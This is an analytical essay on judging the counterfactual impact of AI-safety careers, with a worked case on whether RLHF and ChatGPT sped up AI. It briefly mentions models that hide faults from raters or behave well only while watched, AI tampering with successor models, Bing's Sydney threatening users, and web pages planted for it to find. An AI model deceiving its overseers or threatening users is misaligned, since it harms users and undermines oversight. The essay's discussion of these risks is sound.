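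Protecting AI models against hidden sabotage, an example from Karnofsky, might qualify. It helps even if only three companies in ten manage it, because the world then has three sources of AI it can trust. It also works against both human attackers and AI systems that tamper with their successors. Protection against theft, by contrast, helps little until every leading company has it, because a thief can go to the company that doesn't.

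But Wiblin pointed out that even this could backfire. Some researchers hope that the United States and China will hold back from an AI arms race because each fears that the other has sabotaged its systems, and better protection would remove that fear. Karnofsky thought that frightened governments might well race anyway. As this example shows, a project can only be checked against assumptions somebody has thought of, and DiGiovanni adds that those may not be representative. Checking is still worthwhile, because it takes an afternoon and a project that fails on a known assumption is worse than one that doesn't.

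### Keeping options open

Information is worth most when a decision is close. Suppose that before committing to the 52% project, the newcomer could run a study with a 60% chance of correctly predicting whether it will help or harm. If she joins only when the result is favourable, her expected effect rises from +4 to +12. Even if the delay halved the project's effect, she would do better than by joining immediately. A study that is right only 52% of the time would add nothing, because she would do just as well without it.

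By spending a few months on a side project, she could learn whether companies adopt the group's work and what they use it for, but she wouldn't learn whether the work makes the long-run future better. DiGiovanni thinks leaving decisions to a wiser future doesn't escape cluelessness, since we can't tell what people will do with the resources we leave them. Karnofsky similarly argues that giving a government the option to act is not neutral, because nobody knows who will be in power when it uses the option.

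Waiting is therefore a good response to questions that will have answers by a certain date. She should name the question before she starts, or she may go on preparing indefinitely.

### Stopping work on AI

Some people conclude that they should leave. One former employee of an organisation in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with money and careers, describes quitting in November 2022. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange and a major source of the movement's money, collapsed that month, and OpenAI and Anthropic were starting to race around the same time. It seemed to people close to the writer that their investment in AI safety had mainly sped up AI. The writer was burned out and at first felt guilty for leaving, but now refuses to attempt anything with a large impact without being certain that the impact would be good.

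This reflects a serious moral concern that people who bet on a 52% chance of helping the world are betting with other people's lives, mostly without their agreement. Someone who counts harm as twice as important as an equal benefit needs more than a 67% chance of helping before she acts, which is higher than even Wiblin's 60%.

No action can meet the much higher standard of certainty, though. Karnofsky notes that even giving out bed nets comes close to 50/50 if we count the effects on all future generations. Leaving AI safety also has consequences, so cluelessness is no more a reason to quit than to stay. One reply to the essay accepted that the world would be better off if some people in AI safety stopped working on AI, but denied that anyone should aim for certainty.

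Karnofsky objects that the careful people would be the ones to leave. If everyone who shared his fears stayed away from AI companies, he expects progress would slow only slightly and the result would be bad on balance. He has an interest in believing this, because he works at Anthropic and his wife co-founded it. His argument also concerns everyone leaving together, so it has little bearing on one newcomer. Her own departure would probably change very little, so being miserable in the job and happy elsewhere is a good enough reason to turn it down, though a poor reason to abandon a project she has checked carefully and would do well.

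### The chance of making no difference

Paul Christiano thinks people in this debate worry too much about doing net harm. For anyone seriously trying to do good, he considers the risk that the work doesn't matter far more important. He accepts that perhaps half of all well-intentioned actions make the world worse in the end, through unforeseeable effects. But he doubts that people often change the world much by accident, since changing it on purpose usually takes so much work.

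Christiano applies this to the fear of speeding up AI. Even if he spent all his time trying to advance AI, he would be a small part of that effort, but he is a much larger part of the safety work that would not get done if AI moved faster. Someone replied that if safety researchers are right about important things that other AI researchers have missed, they may also contribute more than their share to making AI powerful. Christiano makes exceptions for people who seek political power or try to undermine others' plans, and has some sympathy for extreme caution in fields like biosecurity.

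He accepts that his own work could do harm. When asked to imagine that his research had turned out badly for the long-term future, he thought the most likely explanation was that he had crowded out people who would have done better. He also thought he might have persuaded others of something false or made irresponsible projects look acceptable.

Whether he is right about priorities depends on how likely the work is to do good rather than harm when it has any effect. Suppose a project has a 90% chance of no effect, a 7% chance of doing 100 units of good and a 3% chance of doing 100 units of harm. Its expected effect is +4, the same as in the 52-to-48 case. If the newcomer could remove all risk of harm, the expected effect would rise to +7. If she could instead halve the chance of no effect while keeping the same odds of good to harm, it would rise to +22.

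Now suppose the odds in the remaining 10% of cases are only 52 to 48, so the project is worth +0.4. Removing the risk of harm raises this to +5.2, while halving the chance of having no effect raises it only to +2.2. The two improvements are equally valuable when the odds are 55 to 45. If she thinks the code-checker's odds are well above that, her first question for the senior researcher should be who will use it. If she thinks they are closer to even, she should first ask him to withhold the training method.

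## Methods for attributing an outcome to one person

Suppose the newcomer took the job, and three years later the code-checker works. Companies use it to catch errors in AI-written software, and one of them has used the training method to build a stronger programming model. A dozen people worked on the project, a foundation paid for it, and a rival group was close behind. Asking how much of the good and harm is hers could mean asking what would have been different without her, or what share of the joint result to attribute to her. These two questions can have very different answers for the same work, such as 0 for one and 50 for the other.

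### What would have been different without her

A person's counterfactual impact is what changed because she acted. MacAskill (2013) applies this idea to jobs in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*. In his example, Sophie could work for a charity as a doctor and save ten lives a week. Many people want such jobs, so if she turned it down, the charity would hire a slightly less skilled doctor who would save nine. Her counterfactual impact would therefore be one life a week.

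MacAskill notes that replacement can be more complicated than this. One reason is that the effect of taking a job also depends on what the runner-up does instead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the newcomer does 10 units of good on the code-checker, where the runner-up would have done 9, and that he does 6 units at another safety group instead. If she would otherwise have left the field for a job with no effect either way, her acceptance added 10 + 6 − 9, or 7 units. If she would otherwise have taken the job at the other group and done 6 units there herself, she added only 1. If the runner-up instead did 6 units of harm by making AI more powerful, her net effect compared with leaving the field is 10 − 6 − 9, or −5 units.

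80,000 Hours, which had introduced many people to the replaceability argument, later qualified it in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015). The article advises asking an employer what they would do if they couldn't hire you, and points out that someone who suits a job well is probably not easy to replace. It also warns that a confident claim of low impact needs far more detailed analysis than people usually give it.

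In research, the replacement often produces the same thing later. If the rival group would have finished an equally good code-checker eight months after her team did, her team gave the world eight extra months of its benefits and also brought forward any harm by eight months. The same reasoning applies within the team. If the runner-up would have needed thirty days longer to do her part, and everyone else was waiting for it, she brought the result forward by thirty days.

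Changing the date can still matter a great deal, for instance if a company hands its programming over to AI systems during those eight months.

### How soon others would have got there

The sociologist Robert Merton thought that someone else was nearly always close to making the same discovery. *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery* (Merton, 1961) argued that all discoveries are in principle "multiples", which several people make independently, and that discoveries made only once are the ones that need explaining. Merton collected 264 cases of multiple discovery. One of his examples was Henry Cavendish, many of whose discoveries remained unknown after his death until other people made them again (*Classics in Historiography of Science*). Many others had noticed the phenomenon too, and by 1963 Merton could list historians, lawyers, engineers, Marxists and anti-Marxists among them.

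Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, reviews studies that tried to measure how often researchers are beaten to a result, which a list of famous cases can't show. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 63% said this had happened to them at least once in their careers, but only 1.2% said it had happened on their current project. Clancy assumes that they were halfway through their projects on average, which implies a risk of about 2.5% per project. In structural biology, researchers deposit the protein structures they have worked out in a shared database before publishing, so the losers of a race leave a record as well as the winners. Researchers there were beaten to 2.9% of proteins. But according to Kellogg Insight's *Scientists Don’t Want to Get Scooped—and It’s Hurting Science*, scientists guessed that their chance of losing such a race was 27%.

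So for an ordinary project, the claim that others were about to publish the same thing is probably wrong. The claim is more plausible for important projects. The most popular group of proteins in the database had almost fifty times as many submissions as the median group. Hill and Stein (2024), in *Race to the Bottom*, explain this with a model in which the projects with the highest potential attract the most competitors, who then hurry and do worse work. In the most competitive races, scientists deposited their results two months faster than for less important proteins. A newcomer who enters a race like that may bring the result forward partly by making her rivals hurry, which may also lower its quality.

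Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, reach a conclusion closer to Merton's. They searched over 40 million articles for papers that had independently displaced the same earlier paper, so that later authors cited the new work instead of the old. They count these as multiple discoveries and conclude that breakthroughs generally have more than one discoverer. They also find that a few discoveries have very many finders, whereas Merton's statistical model assumed independent events. But two papers can displace the same earlier paper by finding different things. *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (2026) argues that nobody can identify breakthroughs from citation patterns, because the measure's concept of disruption is too vague. The counts in Clancy's review are better evidence, though they mostly concern people working on the same thing at the same time.

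Clancy estimates how long an idea would go unpublished if a researcher dropped it. If somebody else has a 2–3% chance of publishing it each year, the chance that nobody does within twenty years is 54–67%. If the yearly chance is 10%, as might be true of an important idea, the chance that nobody does is only 12%.

The newcomer may care only about the years before some deadline, such as the arrival of very powerful AI. If the yearly chance of rediscovery is h, and any rediscovery comes at the end of a year, the expected number of years gained before a deadline D years away is

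(1 − (1 − h)^D) / h.

With ten years to go, this is 8.9 years if h is 2.5%, 6.5 if h is 10%, and 2.0 if h is 50%. The last figure may be the most realistic for a code-checker, since several companies know they want one. The historical rates also come from a time when people did all the research. AI systems that can try obvious next steps will raise h, presumably most for the ideas easiest to test.

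Clancy thinks the discoveries least likely to be made by someone else are those that look unimportant beforehand but turn out to matter, because few people are trying to make them. A researcher on a neglected safety problem may therefore be much harder to replace than a better researcher on a popular one, and any harm she does may also be less likely to have happened without her.

### Dividing a joint result

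Suppose a funder and a researcher produce a result worth 100, and neither could have produced any of it alone. Each then has a counterfactual impact of 100, and these impacts correctly add up to 200 even though the result is worth only 100. Bentham's Bulldog, in *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time*, gives the example of a debater who wins by two votes to one. She and the two judges who voted for her each made the difference between winning and losing the same debate.

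The figures are no use for dividing a prize of 100, though. For that there is the *Shapley value*, which comes from cooperative game theory. Imagine the contributors joining one at a time, note how much each adds on arrival, and average over every possible order. In symbols, contributor i receives

φᵢ = Σ [s!(n − s − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

In this formula, n is the number of contributors, and the sum is over every group S that excludes i. S has s members, and v(S) is what they could produce by themselves. The fraction in front is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i.

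If the funder and the researcher are the only participants, they can arrive in two orders. Whoever arrives last adds 100, so each gets an average of 50. A second case adds an equally able substitute researcher.

| Order of joining | Who adds the 100 |
|---|---|
| Funder, researcher, substitute | Researcher |
| Funder, substitute, researcher | Substitute |
| Researcher, funder, substitute | Funder |
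| Substitute, funder, researcher | Funder |
| Researcher, substitute, funder | Funder |
| Substitute, researcher, funder | Funder |

The funder adds the 100 in four of the six orders, so it is credited with 66.7, and each researcher is credited with 16.7. Each researcher's counterfactual impact has fallen to 0, because either could have done the work without the other, while the funder's is still 100.

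Sempere (2019) argues in *Shapley values* that people who want to do good should maximise their Shapley value instead of their counterfactual impact. Part of his case is that only the Shapley value meets a few simple requirements. The values must add up to the total, people who contribute equally must get equal amounts, and anyone who never adds anything must get nothing. If a project consists of two separate parts, a person's value for the whole must be the sum of her values for the parts.

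He also gives cases where counterfactual impact seems to go wrong. Newton and Leibniz invented calculus independently, so neither had any counterfactual impact on whether the world got it, but each has a Shapley value of half. In another case, two donors with $1,000 each can jointly fund a project worth 15 units of good or separately fund two projects worth 10 units each. If both choose the joint project, each can claim a counterfactual impact of 15, though they would have done 20 units of good by funding the separate projects. Each donor's Shapley value is 7.5 for the joint project and 10 for a separate one, so comparing Shapley values favors the better option.

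But the Shapley value depends heavily on whom we count. The substitute in the table gets 16.7 even if she only waited for an offer. If we leave her out because she did nothing, the researcher who did the work goes back to 50. Sempere accepts this in his own example of a job with several idle applicants. With n applicants, the employer gets n/(n + 1) of the value, which is 87.5% for seven, though he gives 85.7%, the figure for six. His result therefore measures how much each applicant's availability mattered, which is an odd basis for giving credit.

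How one groups the contributors also matters. Splitting the funder into a donor and a board, who must both consent, lowers the researcher's value in the two-party case from 50 to 33.3, although her work is unchanged. Sempere found the same problem in a vaccination example, where treating the government as ten agencies cut a small charity's value from 250,000 vaccinations to about 45,000.

### Why credit is a poor guide to choice

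Derek Parfit explained in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) what goes wrong when people choose by their share of a result. In the chapter "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", he imagines a hundred miners trapped by rising water. Four people can save them all by standing on a platform to raise a lift, and four are ready to do it. A fifth person could join them, or could go elsewhere and save ten other people alone. If he joins, his share of the rescue is twenty lives, which is more than ten. But the miners will be saved without him, so if he joins, the ten other people die and no additional miners live.

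Choosing by shares can also make someone leave when he should stay. Suppose only four people can reach the platform, and one of them could save fifty others by going elsewhere. His share of the rescue is twenty-five lives, fewer than fifty, so he goes, and a hundred miners die. Parfit concludes that the act that benefits people most is the one that leaves them best off, however many others helped to cause the benefit. Choosing between acts therefore means comparing their whole outcomes.

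Shapley values calculated project by project, as in the example of the two donors, are also 20 and 25, so they lead to the same mistakes. Assigning every group the value of the best thing its members could do avoids the second mistake. The man with the alternative then gets 62.5 and the other three get 12.5 each. But this calculation assumes that everybody follows the best plan and then divides the result, so it doesn't tell him whether to walk to the platform.

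The best reply to Sempere uses his own example of two donors. Suppose one has already paid her $1,000 towards the joint project. The other can add 15 units of value by completing it or 10 by funding something else, but a simple use of the Shapley value favours the second option. Sempere's defenders answered that a payment already made should be treated as part of the circumstances, and that the Shapley value then gives the right answer. This works only because one donor is left with a decision to make, and for a single decision-maker the Shapley value is the same as counterfactual impact.

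The defenders have a better argument where people decide repeatedly. If a foundation always waits to see what others will fund, the others learn to adjust their own spending, so their decisions aren't fixed. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* recommends the Shapley value for people who are cooperating and calls it "indisputably correct" in that case. That is too strong, given the difficulty of deciding whom to count. Parfit suggests a remedy that doesn't require dividing credit. He says that someone who has done the best act available to her alone should also ask whether she belongs to a group that could do better together, and whether she could persuade the others, as either of the two donors could by phoning the other.

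A newcomer can treat her colleagues' work as fixed if they will do it whatever she decides. If she and two friends are all still choosing projects, they should compare joint plans before anyone accepts an offer. She can reserve the Shapley value for dividing a prize or settling disputes over credit.

### Harms that many people share

One problem with counterfactual impact is that it can be zero for everyone who contributed to a harm, if each person did enough to cause it alone. In Sempere's example, ten people separately copy and release GPT-2, an early language model, and the total damage is 10 million units whether one of them does it or all ten do. Each person's counterfactual impact is 0 because the other nine would have done it anyway, while each person's Shapley value is −1 million.

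Parfit discusses the simpler case of two people who shoot a third at the same moment, when either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither made the outcome worse, given what the other did. Parfit keeps his view of what it is to harm someone, but denies that only an act's own effects matter. An act can also be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm. These are the acts of the smallest group of people such that, if they had all acted differently, the harm would not have happened. For the model release, the group is all ten people who released it, and excludes bystanders who could not have prevented anything.

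Parfit's test is to find the smallest group whose absence would have changed the outcome, but more than one group can meet it. If five people stand on the platform when four would be enough to save the miners, the miners would have died if any two had stayed away, so ten different pairs meet the test. Many research teams could likewise lose any one member but not two. *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (2004) also reports an objection that Parfit is inconsistent. The philosopher Eggleston argues that if belonging to a group can make an act wrong, then taking part must matter in itself, which Parfit seemed to deny when he told the fifth rescuer to leave. A newcomer offered a project that nine others would do without her still needs to compare what would happen with and without her, though whether that comparison would excuse her is a separate question.

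A researcher shouldn't ignore an effect because it is small. Parfit imagines a thousand wounded men in the desert, in pain from thirst, and a thousand other people who each have a pint of water. These people pour their pints into a cart, and the men share the water equally. Each pint gives each man a thousandth of a pint, too little for him to notice, yet together the pints end his thirst. Similarly, if a thousand researchers each bring powerful AI forward by one hour, together they bring it forward by about six weeks. Parfit argues that small probabilities shouldn't be ignored either. An engineer who neglects a one-in-a-million daily chance of failure in each part of a nuclear reactor will fairly soon cause a disaster if there are enough parts and enough reactors.

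### Counting distant harms and benefits alike

Both methods require deciding which consequences to include. People who judge the AI safety movement harshly often count distant ones, such as the companies it helped to inspire. For example, a talk or training course leads someone to worry about AI, and years later that person founds or joins one of these companies.

In a March 2026 exchange about building up the field, one participant replied that anyone who counts its costs broadly must count its benefits just as broadly. He said the movement has a public record of having long worried about AI for altruistic reasons and tried to solve the problem, and is one of the few places people turn to when working out what to do about AI. He thought these benefits might outweigh the harm DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic did by speeding up AI, though he also found it plausible that building up the field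 had done more harm than good.

Selective counting can make a harmful net effect look beneficial. In an invented example, a training programme does 20 units of good and 5 of harm through its students' own research, 80 units of harm through companies its former students later joined, and 60 units of good through laws that drew on its teachers' advice. Counting everything gives 5 units of net harm, while leaving out the companies gives 75 units of net good.

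| Effects counted | Net effect |
|---|---|
| Nearby effects only | +15 |
| Nearby effects and distant harm | −65 |
| Nearby effects and distant good | +75 |
| Everything | −5 |

A critic can honestly report −65 and a fundraiser +75, with each leaving out something the other considers obvious. Counting every effect doesn't guarantee a result near zero. If the laws had done only 10 units of good, the total would be −55. A consistent evaluator asks the same questions about distant harms and distant benefits, namely whether there is evidence of a connection and what would have happened otherwise. If Google would have built powerful AI without OpenAI, much of the harm of founding OpenAI is that powerful AI comes sooner. But other scientists would presumably have begun to warn about AI at some point too, so much of the benefit of the early warnings is also that they came sooner.

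The same method also has to be used for both good and harm. According to a post on the Uehiro Centre's ethics blog about bankers who give their earnings to charity, people can feel wholly responsible for the good they do but less responsible for the harm, because they share responsibility for it with others. Suppose ten people are all essential to a project that does 100 units of good and 100 of harm. If one member claims all the good because the project needed her, but only a tenth of the harm because ten people were involved, she calculates her net effect as +90. Using either method for both good and harm gives 0.

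The total for a whole movement also obscures differences a newcomer can act on. The same participant thought some field-building efforts were predictably very good and others predictably very bad. His rough test was whether a programme mostly moves people into jobs that reward building more powerful AI or gaining power themselves, or into jobs that reward helping others understand accurately what is going on. The test doesn't measure the size of the effects, but someone running a fellowship could apply it to last year's graduates in an afternoon.

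### The history that did not happen

To work out her counterfactual impact, the newcomer needs to know only what would have happened without her. The Shapley value also requires knowing what every other possible subset of the team would have achieved. A team of twelve has 4,096 subsets, counting the empty one, and only the full team ever existed. The members' shares add up to 100% even if most of the values used to calculate them are guesses.

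Wars and closed borders have occasionally let historians compare groups of scientists who worked almost independently. During the First World War, scientists on opposing sides could barely read each other's journals, and the studies in Clancy's review show that their topics grew less similar each year. During the Cold War, the American mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck on a problem for twenty years and found nobody in America who could help. When contact resumed, he learned that Soviet mathematicians had worked extensively on such problems. The most important results may have crossed the border anyway, so these cases don't settle how replaceable the best work is.

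For a single project, the newcomer can collect some evidence if she starts early. She can write down who else was working on code-checkers when she joined and how far they had got. She can ask who was second choice for her job, and look up three years later what he did. The rival group may show her its dated drafts. This evidence might narrow her estimate of the group's delay from between a month and five years to between four months and a year. She can't determine the exact delay, because the rivals stopped work after reading her team's paper.

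## A worked case: learning from human feedback

RLHF is a real case, unlike the imaginary code-checker, whose numbers we could choose freely. In early 2023 Paul Christiano, one of the developers of RLHF, argued in public with a critic about how much sooner RLHF would bring powerful AI. They agreed on most of what had happened, but their estimates of the effect of ChatGPT, the product that made RLHF famous, differed by a factor of about five.

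### Christiano's work at OpenAI

Christiano first wrote about the idea in 2015. He joined OpenAI full-time in 2017, after a doctorate in learning theory, and eventually ran its language model alignment team (Filan, 2021). He thought the simplest plausible way to align AI was to have people judge a system's actions, perhaps with help from other AI systems, and train it towards the ones they liked. He expected basic versions of this to have problems, because people can't judge everything and a system might behave well only until it no longer had to. He hoped to fix this with more elaborate methods, such as having two models debate before a human judge.

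Before 2017, most of the machine learning researchers Christiano talked to weren't interested in those difficulties, because they thought human judgements were too expensive to train with at all. He worked on RLHF partly to show they were wrong, and partly because the elaborate methods required it.

Christiano considered starting with feedback generated by a program, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him to use real people. This went surprisingly well, and a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 bits of human feedback. Christiano had hoped to finish a version for language models in the first half of 2018, but later said his schedule was too optimistic by a factor of about 2.5. Geoffrey Irving, who was more convinced that language models were the right place to work, started a larger team in 2018 and completed its first RLHF project in 2019. When Irving left for DeepMind,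 Christiano took over, and the team refined the method until it looked ready for products. Ryan Lowe ended up leading the work to put it into products. Christiano left at the start of 2021 to return to theory.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. By January it had about 100 million monthly users, according to analysts at the bank UBS, who could not recall a consumer internet application growing faster.

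### The defence of January 2023

Christiano published a defence of the research that same January. He argued that a field usually progresses by solving real problems one at a time, and that if nobody has built RLHF and watched it fail, few people will listen to a researcher who says it would fail in some exotic way. Debate and similar methods use the same technical parts as RLHF. Safety researchers also needed practice at turning ideas into working systems, which they wouldn't get if they avoided all work that makes AI useful.

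Christiano then replied to several arguments that the research had done harm, including that RLHF makes AI more profitable and so hastens dangerous systems. He answered that it was "just not that important to the bottom line right now". He said companies could get nearly the same result by training a model to imitate good answers, and the more valuable RLHF became, the more certain it was that somebody else would develop it. He added that safety researchers are only a small part of the industry's effort. He also thought that keeping AI unhelpful was a bad way to slow it down, like opposing improvements to the tax system so that voters will hate taxes more.

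Critics also said that RLHF covers up problems. A model trained to please its raters stops doing things that look bad, but may keep doing bad things that raters don't notice. Christiano replied that researchers can still train models without RLHF, or have weak judges do the rating and stronger ones check the results. He thought RLHF made it easier to produce realistic examples of a model misleading its supervisors. This is a good answer about researchers, but the newcomer also worried that managers would see a well-behaved model and stop looking for problems. To that, Christiano replied that companies would have hidden the same faults with cruder methods, so withholding RLHF would not have forced anyone to find a deeper solution.

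Third, Christiano argued that if safety researchers had avoided RLHF, people would have underestimated AI for longer, and progress would have been faster and more abrupt once they found out. Similarly, a company that has never spent more than $1 billion on training a model can suddenly increase its spending tenfold more easily than one that already spends $10 billion. He also expected most useful safety work to happen when researchers had nearly dangerous systems to study. He concluded that these effects cancel most of the benefit of slowing AI progress.

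One commenter objected that it would be better still if people used the delay to decide not to rush, and asked why more advanced AI should favour the careful over the reckless. The word "most" also matters, because a delay that is mostly lost still leaves some extra time. Patel asked Christiano about this in *Paul Christiano* in October 2023. Christiano guessed that if AI development slowed by a year now, faster progress later would cancel half of that gain, or perhaps two thirds, leaving four to six months. By then he thought a pause would be worthwhile despite that loss, since governments had begun to prepare and could use the time.

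Christiano admitted that it would be a powerful objection to RLHF if training on human judgements could never produce safe AI. RLHF would then not have been a first step towards anything, and most of its benefits would be imaginary. He didn't believe the premise, but many of his critics did, so they would have disagreed with him about RLHF even if it had made no money.

### Habryka's ten billion dollars

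Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that he was "very confused" by the claim about the bottom line. ChatGPT had just become a sensation, and in his view RLHF was the only substantial difference between it and GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020. He guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of extra investment, by raising OpenAI's value and starting a race between Google and Microsoft, and that most of this effect was due to RLHF. He also did not think others would have done it anyway, since no other company focused on capabilities had set up its own RLHF programme except Anthropic, where many of the same people worked.

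Christiano found the $10 billion unreasonable and asked how much investment there was in total. Habryka guessed $200–500 billion for 2023, with about $100 billion going to new companies and the rest spent inside firms such as Google and Microsoft. Another commenter thought this far too high. He calculated that $50 billion at each of four big companies would pay for about 55,000 people per company, when each had roughly 100,000 to 200,000 employees in total. He would have guessed $50 billion for the major companies combined.

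$10 billion is a 2–5% increase on Habryka's totals. Christiano said he could probably agree with that figure, and that he had not realised how broadly Habryka was defining investment. He guessed that an increase of this size would bring powerful AI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. Allowing for everything else, he thought not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by 1–4 weeks.

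Habryka's figure was 8–16 weeks. He weighted investment prompted by ChatGPT three to five times as heavily as other AI investment, because he expected more of it to go directly towards building AGI. Applying that weight to Christiano's one or two weeks gives 3–10 weeks, so the weighting explains much of the difference between their estimates. The rest came from a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race much worse, and from his belief that the money increased total investment.

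| Quantity | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in AI investment due to ChatGPT | Probably accepts 2–5% | $10 billion of $200–500 billion |
| RLHF's share of ChatGPT's effect | Small, since imitation would have done almost as well | At least half |
| Delay if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks | 8–16 weeks |

Every number in the table is a guess. Neither man had data on what investors would have done without ChatGPT, and Habryka said he had "randomly guessed" an earlier version of his weighting.

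Habryka also complained that he had told people for two years that RLHF would remove an obstacle to selling AI, and that they had defended the research by denying this. He recalled Christiano arguing that more companies would already be working on RLHF if its commercial effect were going to be so large, but said he might be misremembering. Christiano replied that he had always expected someone to develop RLHF eventually. If both had written down forecasts in 2021, we would know which of them had to change his mind.

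### Whether the effects add up to too much

Christiano also objected to the $10 billion figure because many things affected AI investment, including the existence of OpenAI, Google's decision not to scale up its language models aggressively, Microsoft's willingness to invest, and the surprising success of the transformer, the design on which modern language models are built. If each is given as much influence as Habryka gave ChatGPT, Christiano said, together they would explain far more than the total variation in investment.

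Habryka tried to answer this on its own terms. He guessed that investment varies by about 50% between years, and that half of this variation depends on which products succeed. By that estimate, product success accounted for $50–125 billion, and ChatGPT's $10 billion was 8–20% of that. This seemed reasonable to him for the biggest AI product in years.

Christiano then noticed that his objection had been too strong, because it is the variances of independent causes that add up, not their effect sizes. Suppose 100 independent causes each push investment up or down by $10 billion, so that they mostly cancel. The variance of the total is 100 × 10², or 10,000, so its standard deviation is the square root of that, $100 billion. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, that variation could come from 100 causes as big as the one Habryka claimed, even though their sizes add up to $1,000 billion.

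The same correction applies to Habryka's percentages. If $50–125 billion is one standard deviation, a cause that moves investment by $10 billion explains only 0.6% to 4% of the variance. His claim was therefore more modest than he had made it sound, and he agreed that he had been thinking about the math slightly wrong.

The correction assumes that the causes are independent, but they aren't. For instance, Microsoft's investment depended on OpenAI's existence and on the success of its earlier models. If every pair of the 100 causes had a correlation of just 0.1, each could move investment by only about $3 billion before the total varied too much. So Christiano's original worry is partly justified, but it isn't enough to establish that this particular estimate is too high. Even if a $10 billion effect was possible, that doesn't mean it happened.

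### What would have taken RLHF's place

Christiano thought the disagreement went beyond AI. He tends to believe that fundamentals decide how a technology develops, and he thought Habryka saw a larger role for chance. In Christiano's view, people had failed to notice how good language models had become, but would have noticed by the time of GPT-4 at the latest. He thought ChatGPT made them notice a little earlier, so he preferred to ask how many dollars it had moved forward in time and by how much. Habryka thought ChatGPT had grown so fast that it changed what Google and Microsoft did, and that having both companies competing would also make regulation harder.

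Evidence about how contingent history is can be hard to find, but there is some about what OpenAI could have used in place of RLHF. Shortly before ChatGPT, the company offered two related models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. It had trained the earlier one to imitate outputs that human reviewers rated highly, and the later one by reinforcement learning against a model of human preferences. In comparisons Christiano had seen, the later model was only modestly better. He credited ChatGPT's success to its conversational form, how easy it was to try, and two years of progress that the public had missed.

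The comparison is imperfect because the two models may have differed in their underlying data, and the earlier one had also learned from human ratings. Some people use "RLHF" only for reinforcement learning against a preference model, while others include any training that rewards what reviewers like. The comparison supports Christiano on the narrow definition, but on the broad one both models had RLHF, so we learn nothing about how a product without it would have done.

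Microsoft's new Bing chatbot seemed to provide a better test in February 2023. The chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, was soon insulting and threatening users. The pseudonymous writer Gwern guessed that Microsoft had built it in a hurry without RLHF. Habryka argued that if this was right, Bing showed what the next best method produced, and a company could not sell it. He predicted that Microsoft would have to fix it with RLHF, and offered to bet that more supervised training alone would leave much worse failures than ChatGPT's. Gwern added that comparisons on ordinary tasks are a poor guide to what happens when thousands of people try to make a chatbot misbehave, which is what matters to a company with a reputation to protect.

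But this evidence rests on a guess about how Microsoft trained the system. One commenter thought the company had simply trained it badly. Sydney kept repeating itself, while text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA did not, even though neither used RLHF in the narrow sense. Sydney could also search the web, and users were planting pages for it to find.

John Schulman, who led the creation of ChatGPT, later gave Patel an account that bears on both sides. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and first tuned it with the methods behind its instruction-following models, which were the company's main reinforcement learning effort at the time. The results were sometimes amazing and sometimes "pretty unhinged", so a chatbot could behave like Sydney even after a company with the right methods had worked on it. Schulman attributed much of ChatGPT's steadier behaviour to the chat format. He said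 raters knew intuitively what a helpful robot should be like, whereas "complete this text in a helpful way" was an unclear task for both them and the model.

Patel asked Schulman whether outsiders could have made ChatGPT with OpenAI's public tools. Schulman thought that, with access to the underlying model, they could have got "pretty close" without reinforcement learning, though it would have taken real work. Besides training on human-written examples, they would have needed several rounds in which people corrected the model's own answers, which he said looks a bit more like reinforcement learning.

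Schulman's account is the best evidence available on the replacement because he had built the system, though he was speaking with hindsight. It suggests that Christiano was right that OpenAI could have managed without this particular algorithm. But Christiano probably underestimated how hard that would have been, because the replacement Schulman described is a laborious way of learning from human feedback.

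They also disagreed about who would otherwise have done the work. Christiano thought Schulman would have built something equally good anyway, because Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after seeing GPT-3. Schulman's account of his change of direction agrees with this. Habryka replied that Schulman also cared about safety and might have been talked out of the work. He asked for examples of teams elsewhere that Christiano's circle had not influenced. His request is fair, but no one can meet it now, because every team had been influenced after ChatGPT.

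The claim that RLHF mattered little to revenue soon stopped being true, if it ever was. When Schulman spoke to Patel, the current GPT-4 scored about 100 points higher than the original on a chess-style rating scale, so people would prefer its answer about 64% of the time. Schulman said most of the gain came from work done after the initial training. That work includes much more than RLHF, but Christiano himself had said that RLHF would become more important commercially.

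### From ChatGPT to one researcher

Christiano later said he thought his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had put him among the top 100 people accelerating AI, but not the top 10. He "wildly" guessed that he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent over that period, and perhaps brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

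Christiano's own guess can be reconciled with Habryka's 8–16 weeks, because Habryka's estimate is for ChatGPT and not for Christiano. If RLHF accounts for half of it, RLHF's share is 4–8 weeks. Christiano's share of that depends on how likely it is that, without him, OpenAI would have had no adequate substitute for RLHF in late 2022. To use invented figures, a 20% chance would make his expected contribution about 6–11 days, which is not far from his own guess, and an 80% chance would make it 22–45 days. So even someone who accepts everything Habryka says about ChatGPT must decide how replaceable Christiano was before estimating his part.

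One commenter argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, then Christiano's work did no good either. He replied that developing it sooner matters, as it does in most of science. But then the harm also came sooner, so he needs a reason to think the benefit came forward by more. His reason was that his team developed RLHF before it was worth much commercially, and he expected that companies would have developed it themselves once it was. If, for example, his team had it in 2020 and others would have had it by 2022, safety researchers would have gained two years to work on the next problem, and ChatGPT would still have appeared when it did.

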